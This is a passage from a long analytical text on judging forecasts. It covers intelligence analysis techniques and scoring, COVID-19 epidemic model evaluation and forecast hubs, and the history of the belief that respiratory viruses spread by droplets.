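| Inspectors have found no mobile factory | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| **Total of negative ratings** | **−1** | **−3** | **−4** |
| **Total without Curveball** | **−1** | **−1** | **−2** |

With all four pieces of evidence, the hypothesis that Iraq was making the weapons ranks clearly first. If she removes Curveball's report, it ties with the hypothesis that Iraq was bluffing. She can now see that the case depends on one man, whose reliability some CIA officials already doubted. Knowing this would have helped Powell, even though the table doesn't establish which hypothesis is true.

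The scoring rule in analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) is harder to defend. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) gives an example with five pieces of evidence. Hypothesis A gets ratings of 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2, while hypothesis B gets 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1. ACH ranks B first because it counts only the negative ratings and ignores the strong support for A. Suppose that each of the first four pieces of evidence is twice as likely if A is true, and that the fifth is four times as likely if B is true. By Bayes's rule, the evidence favours A by 4 to 1, since 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 ÷ 4 = 4.

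Mandel and colleagues suspect that the rule comes from a misreading of the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that evidence can refute a universal claim but never prove it. A single black swan disproves the claim that all swans are white. But a single report could rarely disprove a claim such as "Iran is developing a nuclear weapon". ACH also ignores how probable each hypothesis was beforehand, and its handbooks do not clearly define "consistent".

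### What the tests found

A US government handbook says that ACH "has proved to be a highly effective technique" but cites no evidence. In 2014 researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, asked intelligence managers and analysts whether anyone was evaluating structured analytic techniques such as ACH. Their report, *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Artner, Girven and Bruce, 2017), found that none of the agencies they looked at routinely measured how often analysts used the techniques or whether doing so improved the analysis.

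The few earlier studies had mixed results. A US military college published two experiments in 2000. Structured hypothesis testing made analysts much more accurate in one and had little effect in the other. In a 2004 experiment, ACH reduced confirmation bias only among people who were not professional analysts. Other research suggested that appointing a devil's advocate can make a group more confident in its existing view.

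The RAND team also read 63 reports from 2013 and 2014. I count them here by source:

| Reports | Number read | Used or mentioned a technique |
|---|---|---|
| CIA assessments | 29 | 6 |
| National Intelligence Council papers | 14 | 4 |
| Random sample from the CIA and Defense Intelligence Agency | 20 | 8 |

The reports that used a technique generally considered a wider range of outcomes, while many of the others assumed that current trends would continue. But analysts may choose these techniques for questions that already call for several scenarios. Artner and colleagues also judged the quality of the reasoning without checking whether the forecasts came true, and the agencies did not pay for a larger study. Few of the reports, with or without a technique, consistently described the reliability of their sources. The failure to do so had been a central complaint about the Iraq estimate more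 than a decade earlier.

Stephen Coulthart was more positive in his dissertation, *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, which evaluates 12 techniques. Drawing on a random sample of more than 2,000 studies, he found moderate to strong evidence for three of them: ACH, brainstorming and devil's advocacy. A third of the 80 analysts he surveyed at one agency said they never used the techniques. Analysts with training used them more. Time pressure made no detectable difference, although almost everyone RAND interviewed said many analysts found the techniques too slow.

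Coulthart also found that weighing the evidence seemed to matter more than looking for evidence against a hypothesis, which counts against ACH as its handbooks teach it. A small experiment with 21 graduate students had a similar result. Mandel and colleagues reject his favourable verdict on ACH altogether, arguing that the studies behind it were small, often lacked proper control groups and almost never measured accuracy.

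Their own experiment did measure it. They randomly divided 50 British analysts, with an average of 14 months' experience, into two groups. One group took a course in ACH and then had to use it to judge which of four invented tribes a detained man belonged to. The other group did the same task before taking the course, using any method they liked. The analysts knew each tribe's share of the population and how common 12 traits were in each tribe. The man had six of the traits and lacked the rest.

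Because the analysts had all the numbers, the task had a correct answer. If the traits are independent within each tribe, Bayes's rule gives these probabilities:

| Tribe | Share of population | Probability after the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Acanda | 5% | 8% |
| Bango | 20% | 15% |
| Conda | 30% | 46% |
| Dengo | 45% | 31% |

The analysts who used ACH were better at judging which traits were informative, but the control group's probabilities were slightly more accurate and more consistent with one another. Both groups did poorly and, like Tetlock's experts, gave higher probabilities when they considered possibilities separately.

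A statistical correction worked much better than the training. The researchers adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100%, then averaged them across analysts, which reduced the average error by 61%. Suppose an analyst gives the four tribes 20%, 30%, 50% and 40%, which add up to 140%. Subtracting 10 points from each leaves 10%, 20%, 40% and 30%, and reduces her average error from about 10 percentage points to about 3 without any new information about the man.

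Defenders of ACH can object that the analysts were inexperienced and that real intelligence rarely comes with exact numbers. The analysts also worked alone, so the experiment could not show whether a written table helps colleagues find mistakes in each other's reasoning. But other experiments have also found little support for the method. Martha Whitesmith, a British researcher, found that it did not significantly reduce confirmation bias or the influence of the order in which people saw the evidence. In a 2019 paper, Mandeep Dhami and colleagues reported that analysts trained in ACH skipped some of its steps, and found mixed evidence that it reduced confirmation bias.

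### Keeping score

The agencies also funded research on a different kind of reform, recording analysts' probabilities and scoring them. In 2011 their research-funding body, IARPA, started a forecasting tournament between five university teams. The tournament ran for four years and included about 500 questions with clear answers and deadlines, such as whether North Korea would launch a long-range rocket by a certain date.

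Tetlock helped lead one of the teams, the Good Judgment Project, and described it with the journalist Dan Gardner in their 2015 book *Superforecasting*. The project recruited thousands of volunteers and randomly assigned them to different conditions to measure what improved accuracy. About an hour of training in probability made forecasters roughly 10% more accurate, and those working in teams were about 23% more accurate than those working alone.

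IARPA's first-year target was to beat the average of a control group by 20%. The project beat that average by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second, after which IARPA dropped the other teams. The project's best forecasters in the first year, about 2% of the volunteers, had an average Brier score of 0.25, compared with 0.37 for everyone else. Those scores are on a scale that runs to 2 and equal about 0.13 and 0.19 on the scale used here. The best forecasters' lead grew the following year, when it should have shrunk if they had merely been lucky.

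News outlets reported that these "superforecasters" were about 30% more accurate than intelligence analysts with access to secret information. That comparison is less reliable than the results within the tournament, because some of the difference may have come from how the project combined its forecasts.

The agencies had their own source of numerical forecasts, a prediction market on a classified network where employees could bet play money on events. A 2018 study found the market more accurate than the agencies' written reports. But most of the reports gave no numbers, so the researchers had readers estimate the probabilities their wording implied. Mandel replied that it was too soon to tell which was better. The agencies closed the market around 2020.

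The best evidence on analysts' ordinary work comes from Canada, where one intelligence unit attached numerical probabilities to its forecasts for several years. In 2014, Mandel and Alan Barnes, a former head of the unit, scored 1,514 of these forecasts. The analysts were good at distinguishing events that would happen from those that would not, but they erred mainly by being underconfident. Mandel and colleagues note that making the probabilities more extreme removed much of the error. Squaring the odds, for example, turns 75%, or odds of 3 to 1, into 90%, or 9 to 1. The same adjustment would make overconfident forecasts less accurate, so a manager has to score the forecasts first to learn which correction they need.

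### Why scoring did not become routine

The agencies' review programmes assess whether analysts followed good practice, but Artner and colleagues at RAND report that the programmes do not try to assess accuracy. This is partly because people disagree about what the analysts' job is. Many analysts see their job as helping policymakers understand and influence events. The RAND team compares them to a football scout, who helps the coach beat the other team but does not predict the score.

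Opponents of scoring also point out that a good warning can lead the government to prevent the event it predicts. If analysts give an attack a 70% chance and the government prevents it, their Brier score is 0.49, worse than the 0.25 they would have received for saying 50%. Analysts could instead forecast what will happen if the government does nothing, but nobody could check that forecast once the government had acted. This is a serious problem for terrorism warnings, but it matters much less for questions that Washington barely affects, such as the result of a foreign election, or for questions of fact, such as whether a country has a stockpile.

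Another objection is that the questions easiest to score may not be the most important. Tournament questions can cover whether a government will fall by June, but a president may care more about why it is weak and what would replace it. Scoring could also encourage analysts to choose easy questions. These are good reasons not to judge analysts by their scores alone, but weaker reasons to keep no scores at all, because without them the agencies have little way of knowing whether a standard or technique makes analysts' judgments more accurate.

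Scores would also create political risks, because critics in Congress could use a year of poor scores against an agency. Fingar's decision to merge the agencies' results shows how much managers worried about comparisons between agencies. An agency can defend itself after a failure by showing that its analysts followed the rules, but a poor average score is harder to explain away.

### The rules under political pressure

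The standards have lasted. ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives* still includes Directive 203, and a 2022 law requires annual training in the standards, according to the U.S. Code's *Collection, Analysis, and Sharing of Intelligence*. Outside scrutiny has weakened in one respect. The original 2004 act required a report to Congress every December on the reviews of analysis, as an earlier edition of the U.S. Code shows. The act as amended to December 2025 no longer requires one, though it requires an annual survey of intelligence staff about objectivity.

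In 2025 the standards became part of a political dispute. The National Intelligence Council had concluded that Venezuela's government was probably not directing the gang Tren de Aragua, which contradicted the Trump administration's justification for some deportations. Just Security reports that within days of the assessment's release in May, Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, dismissed the council's acting chair and his deputy. Her deputy chief of staff accused them of politicising intelligence. Gabbard also moved the council and the office that prepares the president's daily brief from CIA headquarters to ODNI, and in August announced plans to cut ODNI's staff by more than 40%.

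That summer, Gabbard also accused earlier intelligence officials of conspiring to mislead the public about Russian interference in the 2016 election. A review commissioned by the CIA's director found some faults in the speed and sourcing of their assessment of that interference. But it judged the assessment "robust and consistent with" Directive 203, according to *Tulsi Gabbard abandoned intelligence standards with Obama treason allegation* (2025), an opinion article in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution.

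The directive gave the reviewers a published standard to apply, which they would not have had before 2007. It does less to protect analysts whose conclusions are unwelcome. The ombudsman who hears their complaints about political interference works inside ODNI and reports to one of the director's deputies.

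## Pooling and scoring rival models: epidemic forecasting after COVID-19

During the pandemic, epidemic forecasters adopted the routine scoring that US intelligence agencies had avoided. Dozens of teams sent forecasts to public websites every week, and anyone could compare them with what happened. A few researchers had tried this earlier with influenza and dengue. The practice spread in 2020 because governments were relying on models that disagreed with one another and were sometimes badly wrong.

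### From a reproduction number to a forecast

Most teams advising governments in Western Europe used compartment models. The simplest kind divides a population into people who are susceptible, infected, or removed because they have recovered or died. Each day it moves people from one group to the next:

new infections = *β* × infected people × susceptible share of the population

people leaving the infected group = *γ* × infected people

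Here *β* is the number of people an infected person would infect per day if everyone else were susceptible, and *γ* is the share of infected people who recover or die each day. The reproduction number, R, is the number of people each infected person infects, which is *β*/*γ* multiplied by the share of the population that is susceptible.

Suppose *β* is 0.3 and *γ* is 0.2, so R starts at 1.5. If 1,000 people are infected, 300 more catch the disease that day and 200 leave the infected group, which makes 1,100 the next day. The number infected grows by about 10% a day at first, then more slowly as fewer people remain susceptible. R falls to 1 and the epidemic peaks when a third of the population is no longer susceptible. To forecast deaths, modellers multiply infections by the share of infected people who die and add a delay of several weeks.

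Small errors in R grow because each day's infections produce the next day's. SPI-M-O's *Summary of further modelling of easing restrictions* (2021), a paper from the group that supplied modelling to the UK government's scientific advisers, put R in England between 1.2 and 1.5 in early July 2021. It gave the matching doubling time as 11 to 20 days. If infections start at 1,000 a day and keep doubling at those speeds, the two ends of the estimate soon move far apart:

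| Time | Doubling every 20 days | Doubling every 11 days | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks | 2,100 | 3,800 | 1.8 |
| 6 weeks | 4,300 | 14,100 | 3.3 |
| 12 weeks | 18,400 | 198,900 | 10.8 |

Small errors in other inputs can cause large forecast errors even without growth. A vaccine that is 98% effective against hospital admission leaves 2% of the original risk, and one that is 94% effective leaves 6%. A modeller who is off by those four percentage points will misestimate admissions among vaccinated people by a factor of three.

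The simple model also assumes that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. But people vary widely in how many others they meet, and those with the most contacts tend to catch the disease early. Models that ignore this can greatly overestimate how many people will catch it before the epidemic starts to shrink.

### Georgia, Sweden and England

In April 2020 the US state of Georgia was about to let some businesses reopen. Massachusetts General Hospital's *New Online COVID-19 Model Reveals How Lifting or Extending Different Social-Distancing Measures* (2020) announced a simulator for comparing such policies. According to the simulator, lifting Georgia's restrictions gradually over the next month could result in over 23,000 deaths, compared with about 2,000 if they were kept until July.

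This model projected over 23,000 deaths in Georgia by August, with the surge coming two to three months after restrictions ended, according to a local television report from the time, 11Alive's *COVID-19 simulator sees a second wave of cases in Georgia*. Georgia had counted 5,632 deaths by 31 August, according to 11Alive's *Coronavirus in Georgia*, so the projection was about four times too high. *Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed* (Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner, 2020) says that the model predicted those deaths within a month of reopening, when only 896 occurred, which would be an error by a factor of 26. But the month in the hospital's announcement was the period for lifting restrictions, not for the projected deaths.

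That is still a large error, and a rival model did better. In May, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported that IHME expected nearly 5,000 deaths in Georgia by August. Working back from the state's daily figures gives a count of about 3,800 at the start of August.

A projection for Sweden failed more clearly. Researchers adapted the Imperial College model to Sweden, which had much looser rules than most of Europe. They projected a median of 96,000 deaths (95% range 52,000 to 183,000) under the country's existing strategy, and a May peak requiring more than 40 times the usual number of intensive-care beds. *Mathematical Models for COVID-19 Pandemic* reports that Sweden had fewer than 5,000 deaths by 18 June and that at least 20% of its intensive-care capacity was unused at the peak.

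The UK's advisers had the opposite problem in July 2021, when England was about to lift its remaining restrictions. They expected hospital admissions to peak at between 100 and 10,000 a day, according to *The need for methodological pluralism in epidemiological modelling*, by Streicher, Broadbent and Hellewell. The peak was about 1,000, which fell within that range, but the paper suggests the range was too wide to be useful for planning.

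That range does not appear in the text of the advisers' paper. It seems to come from a chart of four scenarios, in which R on the day of reopening was 1.1, 1.5, 1.8 or 2.1. In the two lower scenarios admissions rose slightly and then fell, and in the two higher ones they were still rising six weeks later. It is a little unfair to call these scenarios a single forecast, but the advisers did not say how likely each one was, so a hospital manager could not have used the chart to narrow the range. The minutes of SAGE, the main advisory committee, included a more helpful estimate, quoted in HFMA's *Covid reader*, a digest for health-service finance staff, that admissions were "likely to reach at least 1,000 per day".

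The chart's range for the next two weeks was too narrow. Actual admissions were above the upper limit until about the end of July, even though admissions for much of that period depended on infections that had already happened. The projection for the next two months was very vague.

In December 2021, as the Omicron variant spread, the advisers projected that deaths in England would peak at 600 to 6,000 a day unless the government tightened restrictions significantly. The government did not do so, and deaths peaked at 202 a day.

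A simple check would have raised doubts about the upper figure for deaths. Streicher and colleagues compared the 6,000 deaths with the advisers' upper figure of 10,000 admissions, which implies a ratio of deaths to admissions of 60%. That ratio had been 43% in England's first wave, 32% in the second and 16% in the third, and it was 9% in South Africa, where Omicron had already peaked. On 19 December, Streicher had posted his own estimate, scaled up from deaths in the South African province of Gauteng, with a worst case equivalent to 295 deaths a day in England. One good forecast does not prove that his method is better, but he published it before the peak.

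### Projections and people's behaviour

Modellers reply that critics are treating conditional projections as forecasts. *Reflections On Epidemiological Modeling To Inform Policy During The COVID-19 Pandemic*, by Jit, Ainslie and colleagues, makes this argument and adds that a frightening projection may lead a government or the public to act and so prevent the outcome. It quotes the mathematical biologist Nina Fefferman, who said that in an ideal world every prediction of an outbreak "would end up failing".

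One proposal is to judge scenario models partly by whether policymakers found them useful, and all models by whether the modellers followed good practice. Both are worth knowing, but neither measures accuracy. For example, a government can find a wrong projection useful because it supports a decision already made.

The reply is strongest where modellers stated the condition in advance. In mid-July 2021, SPI-M-O (2021) labelled its weekly projections as counterfactuals because they left out the reopening planned for 19 July. It would be unfair to count those projections as failures, but later data could not test them either, because the government was about to reopen and the projections assumed it would not.

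The longer-range scenarios for July 2021 assumed that people would not change their behaviour as infections rose. Most people become more careful when a disease is spreading around them, so a model with this assumption will tend to project waves that are too large. Modellers can present such a projection as an upper limit, but if they present it as one of several plausible futures, they are making a claim about how people behave, which can be wrong.

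A fair test would use an independent measure of behaviour to decide which scenario came true, and then score only that one. Modellers at the University of Warwick produced suitable scenarios. They projected that, with the vaccines working as expected, hospital admissions in England would peak at 500 to 950 a day if people took about seven months to return to their old habits, and at 1,300 to 4,800 if they took one month. Researchers could use CoMix, a continuing survey of how many contacts adults had, to see how quickly people had gone back to normal, and then compare the matching scenario with the actual peak of about 1,000. Choosing the scenario by looking at admissions would make the test unfair, because with enough scenarios one will always fit.

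Modellers can also rerun an old model with the actual policies and movements of people as inputs. If the model is still wrong, they cannot blame unexpected policies or movements. Streicher and colleagues say that the UK's advisers never did this, and that they should at least have checked whether their models beat a simple continuation of recent trends. Hellewell, who had worked on one of the UK's modelling teams, wrote in November 2021 that modellers kept using "essentially unverified models" at each new wave. This criticism goes slightly too far. The July paper mentions a separate group that estimated total deaths with a much simpler method and got results similar to Warwick's. One team later found that admissions up to September 2021 had mostly stayed within its 95% ranges, although wide ranges make that easier.

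Forecasters can prepare for the test by giving a number for each condition beforehand. In *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, researchers asked experts in late April 2020 how many daily cases Georgia would have in mid-May if it continued to reopen, and how many if it did not. They could later check only the forecast for the path Georgia took, not the other forecast or the experts' estimate of the difference reopening would make. Asking the same two questions about many states, only some of which reopen, would test such estimates much better.

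### The forecast hubs

On 3 June 2020, eight American models forecast US deaths for a week about three weeks away. Ioannidis and colleagues noted that the forecasts ranged from 2,419 to 11,190. They could compare them because all eight teams had submitted their forecasts to the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst had started that April with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). More than 100 models eventually took part, according to *A retrospective assessment of COVID-19 model performance in the USA*.

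A hub collects forecasts in one format. *Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations*, by Sherratt, Gruson and colleagues, describes the European hub, which covered 32 countries. Every week, each team could forecast the number of reported cases and deaths in each country for each of the next four weeks, which made 256 possible targets (2 × 32 × 4). The organisers would check all the forecasts against the same published data. Teams had to submit within two days of the end of the week's data, and a program rejected files with errors such as negative deaths.

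For each target, a team gave up to 23 quantiles, each a value that the team thought the outcome had a stated chance of falling below. If a team's 10% quantile is 100 deaths and its 90% quantile is 200, the team thinks there is an 80% chance that the number will be between 100 and 200. The hub published every forecast, along with an ensemble.

At first the European ensemble was the mean of the teams' forecasts. The organisers soon found that one extreme forecast could badly distort it, and in July 2021 they switched to the median, or middle value. If five models forecast 100, 110, 120, 130 and 1,000 deaths, the mean is 292 and the median is 120.

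This format removes several of the excuses that Tetlock's experts used. Every forecast has a deadline, a probability and a known source for the outcome. The confusion about Georgia's 23,000 deaths would have been very unlikely in a hub, where each number is for a particular week.

### The interval score

The Brier score works for events that either happen or do not. For numbers such as weekly deaths, the hubs score each interval by adding its width to a penalty for missing:

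interval score = width + (2/*α*) × distance by which the outcome fell outside

Here *α* is the probability the forecaster gives to outcomes outside the interval, and lower scores are better. For an 80% interval, *α* is 0.2, so the distance from the interval to an outcome outside it is multiplied by 2/0.2 = 10. If the interval is 100 to 200 and the outcome is 260, the score is 100 + 10 × 60 = 700. If the outcome is 150, the score is the interval's width, 100.

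With this penalty, forecasters score best by giving their honest range. Raising the upper limit by one death always adds 1 to the score, but it cuts the penalty by 10 if the outcome is above the limit, so it is worth doing only if the chance of such an outcome is more than 10%. The best upper limit therefore has exactly a 10% chance above it. By the same reasoning, the best lower limit has a 10% chance below it, which leaves an 80% chance that the outcome falls between them.

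A very wide forecast interval scores badly even when it contains the outcome. Suppose the UK's advisers had given 100 to 10,000 daily admissions as an 80% interval, and admissions had peaked at 1,000. They would have scored 9,900, the width of the interval, where lower scores are better. An interval of 500 to 900 would have missed the peak but scored only 1,400, with 400 for its width and 10 × 100 for missing by 100 admissions.

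The hubs apply this formula to several intervals, from narrow to very wide, and average the results with the error of the median forecast to get the weighted interval score. The score is measured in cases or deaths, so it is higher for big countries and big waves. Evaluators therefore usually divide a model's score by a rival model's score on the same targets.

### What the scores showed

The largest evaluation of death forecasts came from the US hub. Cramer and colleagues published its results in 2022, and *Evaluation of respiratory disease hospitalisation forecasts using synthetic outbreak data* (Béchade, Lundh and Gerlee, 2025) summarises them. About two-thirds of the 27 models did better than a naive baseline. No single model stood out, and the ensemble was the most accurate on average.

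Cases are harder to forecast than deaths. People who die of COVID-19 usually test positive well beforehand, so many of the deaths in the next fortnight will be among people already in the case counts. Case forecasters have much less advance information, although accurate case forecasts would be more useful. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, by Lopez and colleagues (2024), evaluated the US hub's case forecasts. Most models beat a naive baseline overall, and ensembles did best, but the forecasts were least reliable when cases were changing fast. While cases were climbing in the winter of 2020 and in the Delta and Omicron waves, the models' 95% intervals contained the actual number less than half the time. The stated uncertainty was most misleading at the start of a wave, when hospitals most need a warning.

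The European results covered the year from March 2021. The ensemble scored better than 83% of the individual models' forecasts of cases and 91% of their forecasts of deaths. Its accuracy declined over the four-week forecast horizon for cases but held steady for deaths. Sherratt and colleagues also tried giving more weight to models with good records, and found that this mattered less than using the median instead of the mean. These comparisons between models show that the ensemble was a sensible choice, but not that it was accurate enough for planning.

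For *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* (2021), Bracher, Wolffram and colleagues fixed their evaluation rules before the forecasts began, so they could not choose whichever measure favoured the ensemble. Thirteen teams took part over ten weeks in late 2020. Most were overconfident, and the ensemble did well without clearly beating the best single models. For German cases two weeks ahead, the median ensemble's average score was 25,017, less than 5% better than the 26,195 scored by a method that simply extended the latest trend. In Poland the ensemble's advantage over the same method was 28%.

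Another team entered human forecasters in the German and Polish hub. Thirty-two people, about half of whom considered themselves experts in forecasting or epidemiology, submitted estimates on a website without the help of a model. The organisers averaged these estimates each week and compared the result with the ensemble of models. For forecasts two weeks ahead, the humans scored 11% better than the ensemble on cases and 26% worse on deaths.

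Human forecasters could take the news into account, and they adjusted fastest to the new trend when Germany announced a partial lockdown in early November 2020. The ensemble adjusted slowest. For deaths, the models could calculate from recent cases, which people do less well in their heads. But the human sample was small. A typical forecast combined the views of six people, most participants dropped out after one week, and the only two who took part every week were among the researchers running the study.

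### Changes since the pandemic

The original US hub stopped in autumn 2023, but hubs have become a standard way to organise epidemic forecasting. In 2022, the US government also opened a Center for Forecasting and Outbreak Analytics within the CDC, which gave this work a permanent office it had lacked in 2020.

Forecast hubs predict only a few weeks ahead, but governments also want to know what will happen over the coming months under different policies. Scenario hubs ask several teams to model the same set of conditions, such as a fast or slow vaccination campaign. This makes the conditional forecasts easier to compare and check. The organisers of the US scenario hub found that their scenarios stayed close to reality for about 22 weeks on average before a new variant invalidated them. Jit and colleagues warn that averaging scenario models makes it less clear how a given condition produces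 a given result.

Modellers have made less progress with behaviour. The London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine (LSHTM) said in July 2021 that changes in behaviour would be among the most important influences on the size of the coming wave. Its modellers used Google data on people's movements. In 2025, Béchade and colleagues tested a model that uses similar data, and it was one of the better models for forecasts two weeks ahead. But movement data cover only past behaviour, so modellers still have to assume what people will do next.

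The alternative is to make behaviour respond to the epidemic inside the model. In a simple invented example, R = 2.5 / (1 + daily deaths/100), so people halve their contacts when deaths reach 100 a day. R falls to 1 at 150 deaths a day, and the epidemic tends to settle near that level instead of growing until most people have caught the disease. If people react twice as strongly, it settles near 75. The forecast then depends on people's fear, which nobody can measure well and which may fade after a few months. Bracher and colleagues consider such social and political reactions a more fundamental limit on forecasting than poor data.

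The UK's official pandemic inquiry reported on scientific advice in November 2025. Hallett (2025), in *Core decision-making and political governance*, found that SAGE, which had met 105 times by February 2022, was not built for an emergency of that length. She wanted it to have a clear reporting line from the start of any future emergency. She also quoted the government's former chief scientific adviser, Patrick Vallance, who said that officials receiving the advice need to understand enough science and data to absorb it. Better-informed officials might have asked in December 2021 why Omicron was expected to kill so many of the people it put in hospital. The UK government (2026) published its response in March.

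The inquiry's best-known finding relied on a model. According to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry*, the inquiry said that a mandatory lockdown on or soon after 16 March 2020, a week earlier than the actual one, would have reduced deaths in England in the first wave by about 23,000. No outcome can confirm this estimate, because the earlier lockdown did not happen. The estimate also depends on how much people had already changed their behaviour after the government's advice of 16 March. Streicher and colleagues estimate that R in London was below 1 before the lockdown began on 23 March. The Imperial team later reduced its estimate of how much the lockdown had achieved, because people had started to keep apart before it.

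### Errors that all the models share

Averaging forecasts cannot remove an error they all share, as with the economists who missed the recessions of 2008 and 2009. If each model's error is the sum of a shared part and an independent part, then for an average of *n* models:

expected squared error = (shared error)² + (typical independent error)² / *n*

Suppose every model's forecast is 30 deaths too high for a common reason, and each also has an independent error, typically of 40. A single model will typically be wrong by 50. An average of four models will typically be wrong by about 36 and an average of 16 by about 32, and adding more models will not bring the typical error below 30.

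In the week ending 7 November 2020, cases in Germany rose more slowly than almost every model had forecast, so the ensemble had few low forecasts to balance the high ones. The UK's projections for Omicron came from only two models, both from British universities and both of the same general type, so their agreement was weak evidence that either was right.

Disagreement between models is a useful warning, but agreement is less reassuring. In 324 simulated epidemics, Béchade and colleagues found that the ensemble's error was small when its members agreed closely. But all the epidemics came from one simulator, and its rules stayed fixed throughout each one, whereas the real virus changed when new variants appeared.

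Adding different kinds of forecasters works better than adding more of the same kind. South Africa's modelling group forecast the first wave badly and decided not to publish model-based projections for the second. By the third, it was using compartment models for the longer term and simple trend-based forecasts for the next few weeks. It correctly judged that the country could get through the Omicron wave without tighter restrictions. The human forecasters in Germany and Poland also added information that the models lacked.

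Even a varied group of forecasters will share some beliefs that their forecasts never test. The teams in the hubs fitted their models to the same counts of cases and deaths, which look much the same whether people catch a virus from nearby droplets or from the air across a room.

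## Replacing a core assumption: how respiratory viruses spread through the air

Epidemic modellers could forecast cases without knowing how the virus spread between people, but hospitals, schools and governments needed to know because the route determines which precautions work. They relied on specialists in infection control and public health, most of whom believed in early 2020 that respiratory infections travel in large droplets. This was a core assumption because so much of their advice depended on it, and over the next two years they had to give up much of that belief.

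### What the droplet assumption predicted

On this view, a sick person coughs or sneezes out wet droplets, which land in someone else's eyes, nose or mouth or fall to the ground within a metre or two. People can also pick up the virus by touching contaminated surfaces. The rival view was that people mostly breathe the virus in, on floating particles called aerosols. These are most concentrated close to the infected person, but they can build up in a closed room. The two views lead to different advice:

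| Question | If large droplets spread the virus | If people inhale it |
|---|---|---|
| Is two metres far enough? | Nearly always | Not in a stuffy room |
| Does ventilation help? | Hardly | Yes |
| Is it safer outdoors? | Not much, at the same distance | Yes |
| Which mask protects the wearer? | A loose surgical mask, with eye protection | A respirator that seals against the face |
| Do plastic screens help? | Yes | Little, and they may do harm |

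Under both views, people standing close together would infect each other most easily, but for about a century specialists mistakenly treated infection at close range as evidence for droplets.

### How droplets became the default

Two papers trace the history: *How did we get here* (Randall, Ewing and colleagues, 2021) and *What were the historical reasons for the resistance to recognizing airborne transmission* (Jimenez, Marr and colleagues, 2022). Several of the researchers had argued publicly that COVID-19 was airborne, so they were parties to the dispute, but the papers rely largely on old publications that others can check.

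For most of history, doctors blamed many diseases on miasma, or bad air. They lost faith in it in the nineteenth century, after researchers showed that cholera spreads through water and malaria through mosquitoes. In 1910 Charles Chapin, the health officer of Providence, Rhode Island, argued in an influential book that most infections pass by contact or at close range. He played down airborne spread partly because, in his experience, people who believed that air carried disease could not be taught to avoid contact.

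Chapin knew of evidence against his view. A microbiologist had gargled with an easily recognised bacterium and recited Shakespeare in the empty House of Commons, and colonies grew on plates more than 21 metres away. But Chapin saw no evidence that airborne spread mattered for most common diseases, and he took this lack of evidence as a reason to discard the idea.

In the 1930s the engineer William Wells and his wife Mildred, a physician, began experiments on airborne infection. They suspected that measles and tuberculosis spread this way, and critics accused them of reviving the miasma theory. Ultraviolet lamps that disinfected the air in some schools greatly reduced measles and chickenpox. Later trials elsewhere had mixed results, which sceptics took as evidence against airborne spread. Jimenez and colleagues point out that the children in those trials also shared air on school buses and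 in other places without lamps.

Alexander Langmuir, who led epidemiology at the CDC for two decades, had helped study illness in military barracks. When the army reduced crowding, illness fell. Langmuir's group assumed that distance would make no difference to an airborne disease, so they concluded that droplets were responsible.

Invented numbers can illustrate how much that assumption mattered. Suppose the researchers thought illness had a 90% chance of falling with distance if droplets were responsible, and a 10% chance if the disease was airborne. Finding that illness did fall with distance would then favour droplets by 9 to 1. But exhaled aerosols also thin out with distance, so the second figure should have been closer to 80%. The likelihood ratio is then 9 to 8, which is almost no evidence for droplets.

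William Wells's last project finally convinced sceptics that tuberculosis spreads through the air. For two years, his colleagues Richard Riley and Cretyl Mills piped air from a tuberculosis ward to 150 guinea pigs, and about three a month became infected. None were infected in a second group, which breathed the same air after it had been disinfected with ultraviolet light. Riley and Mills published the results in 1962. Experts had classed other diseases as droplet-borne without requiring comparable evidence.

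Specialists then accepted airborne spread one disease at a time, and only where they could rule out everything else. When smallpox spread over a long distance in Germany in 1970, the investigators reported that all of them had at first been prejudiced against an airborne explanation, and the outbreak was described as "a unique exception". Specialists did not accept airborne spread of measles and chickenpox until the 1980s. By Lakatos's test these revisions were degenerating, since each one accommodated a failure without predicting anything new. At least one leading opponent, Langmuir, eventually admitted that Wells had been right about measles, contrary to Planck's principle that opponents of a new idea die out rather than change their minds.

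### The five-micron boundary

In 2020, guidance from the CDC and the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations health agency, still drew the line between droplets and aerosols at 5 microns, or five thousandths of a millimetre. Anything larger was supposed to fall within a metre or two. Wells had calculated in 1934 that a 10-micron particle takes about ten minutes to fall two metres in still air. For small particles, the time is inversely proportional to the square of the diameter, which gives roughly these figures:

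| Diameter | Time to fall two metres in still air |
|---|---|
| 1 micron | 16 hours |
| 5 microns | 40 minutes |
| 10 microns | 10 minutes |
| 100 microns | 6 seconds |

A 5-micron particle therefore has plenty of time to cross a room, and the air in real rooms is never still. Wells put the boundary at about 100 microns, and a particle of that size has 8,000 times the volume of a 5-micron one.

Randall and colleagues traced the smaller number back through citations. Many documents gave no source, and others led to Wells, whose 1934 papers do not mention it. The number seems to come from industrial hygiene studies of the 1930s and 1940s, which found that only particles of up to about 5 microns reach the deepest parts of the lungs. Tuberculosis has to reach those parts to cause infection, and in the 1960s it was the only disease that most specialists accepted as airborne. Later writers apparently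 confused the size that gets deep into the lungs with the size that stays in the air. The researchers found no document in which anyone explicitly makes this mistake, so their explanation is a reconstruction, though a convincing one. The coronavirus can also infect the nose and throat, which much larger inhaled particles can reach.

The rule of one to two metres has a separate origin. During the Crimean War a British commission recommended at least three feet between soldiers' beds, and this spacing reduced respiratory illness. Jimenez and colleagues think the droplet assumption lasted partly because this advice works fairly well whichever view is right. The rules were also simple to teach and less frightening than the idea of infected air.

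### From denial to "airborne"

On 28 March 2020 the WHO said on social media that COVID-19 was definitely not airborne and called claims to the contrary misinformation. It made an exception for a few medical procedures that it thought produced aerosols, such as putting a tube into a patient's windpipe, so it recommended respirators for health workers only during those procedures. Later studies found that breathing, talking and coughing produce more aerosols than many of those procedures do.

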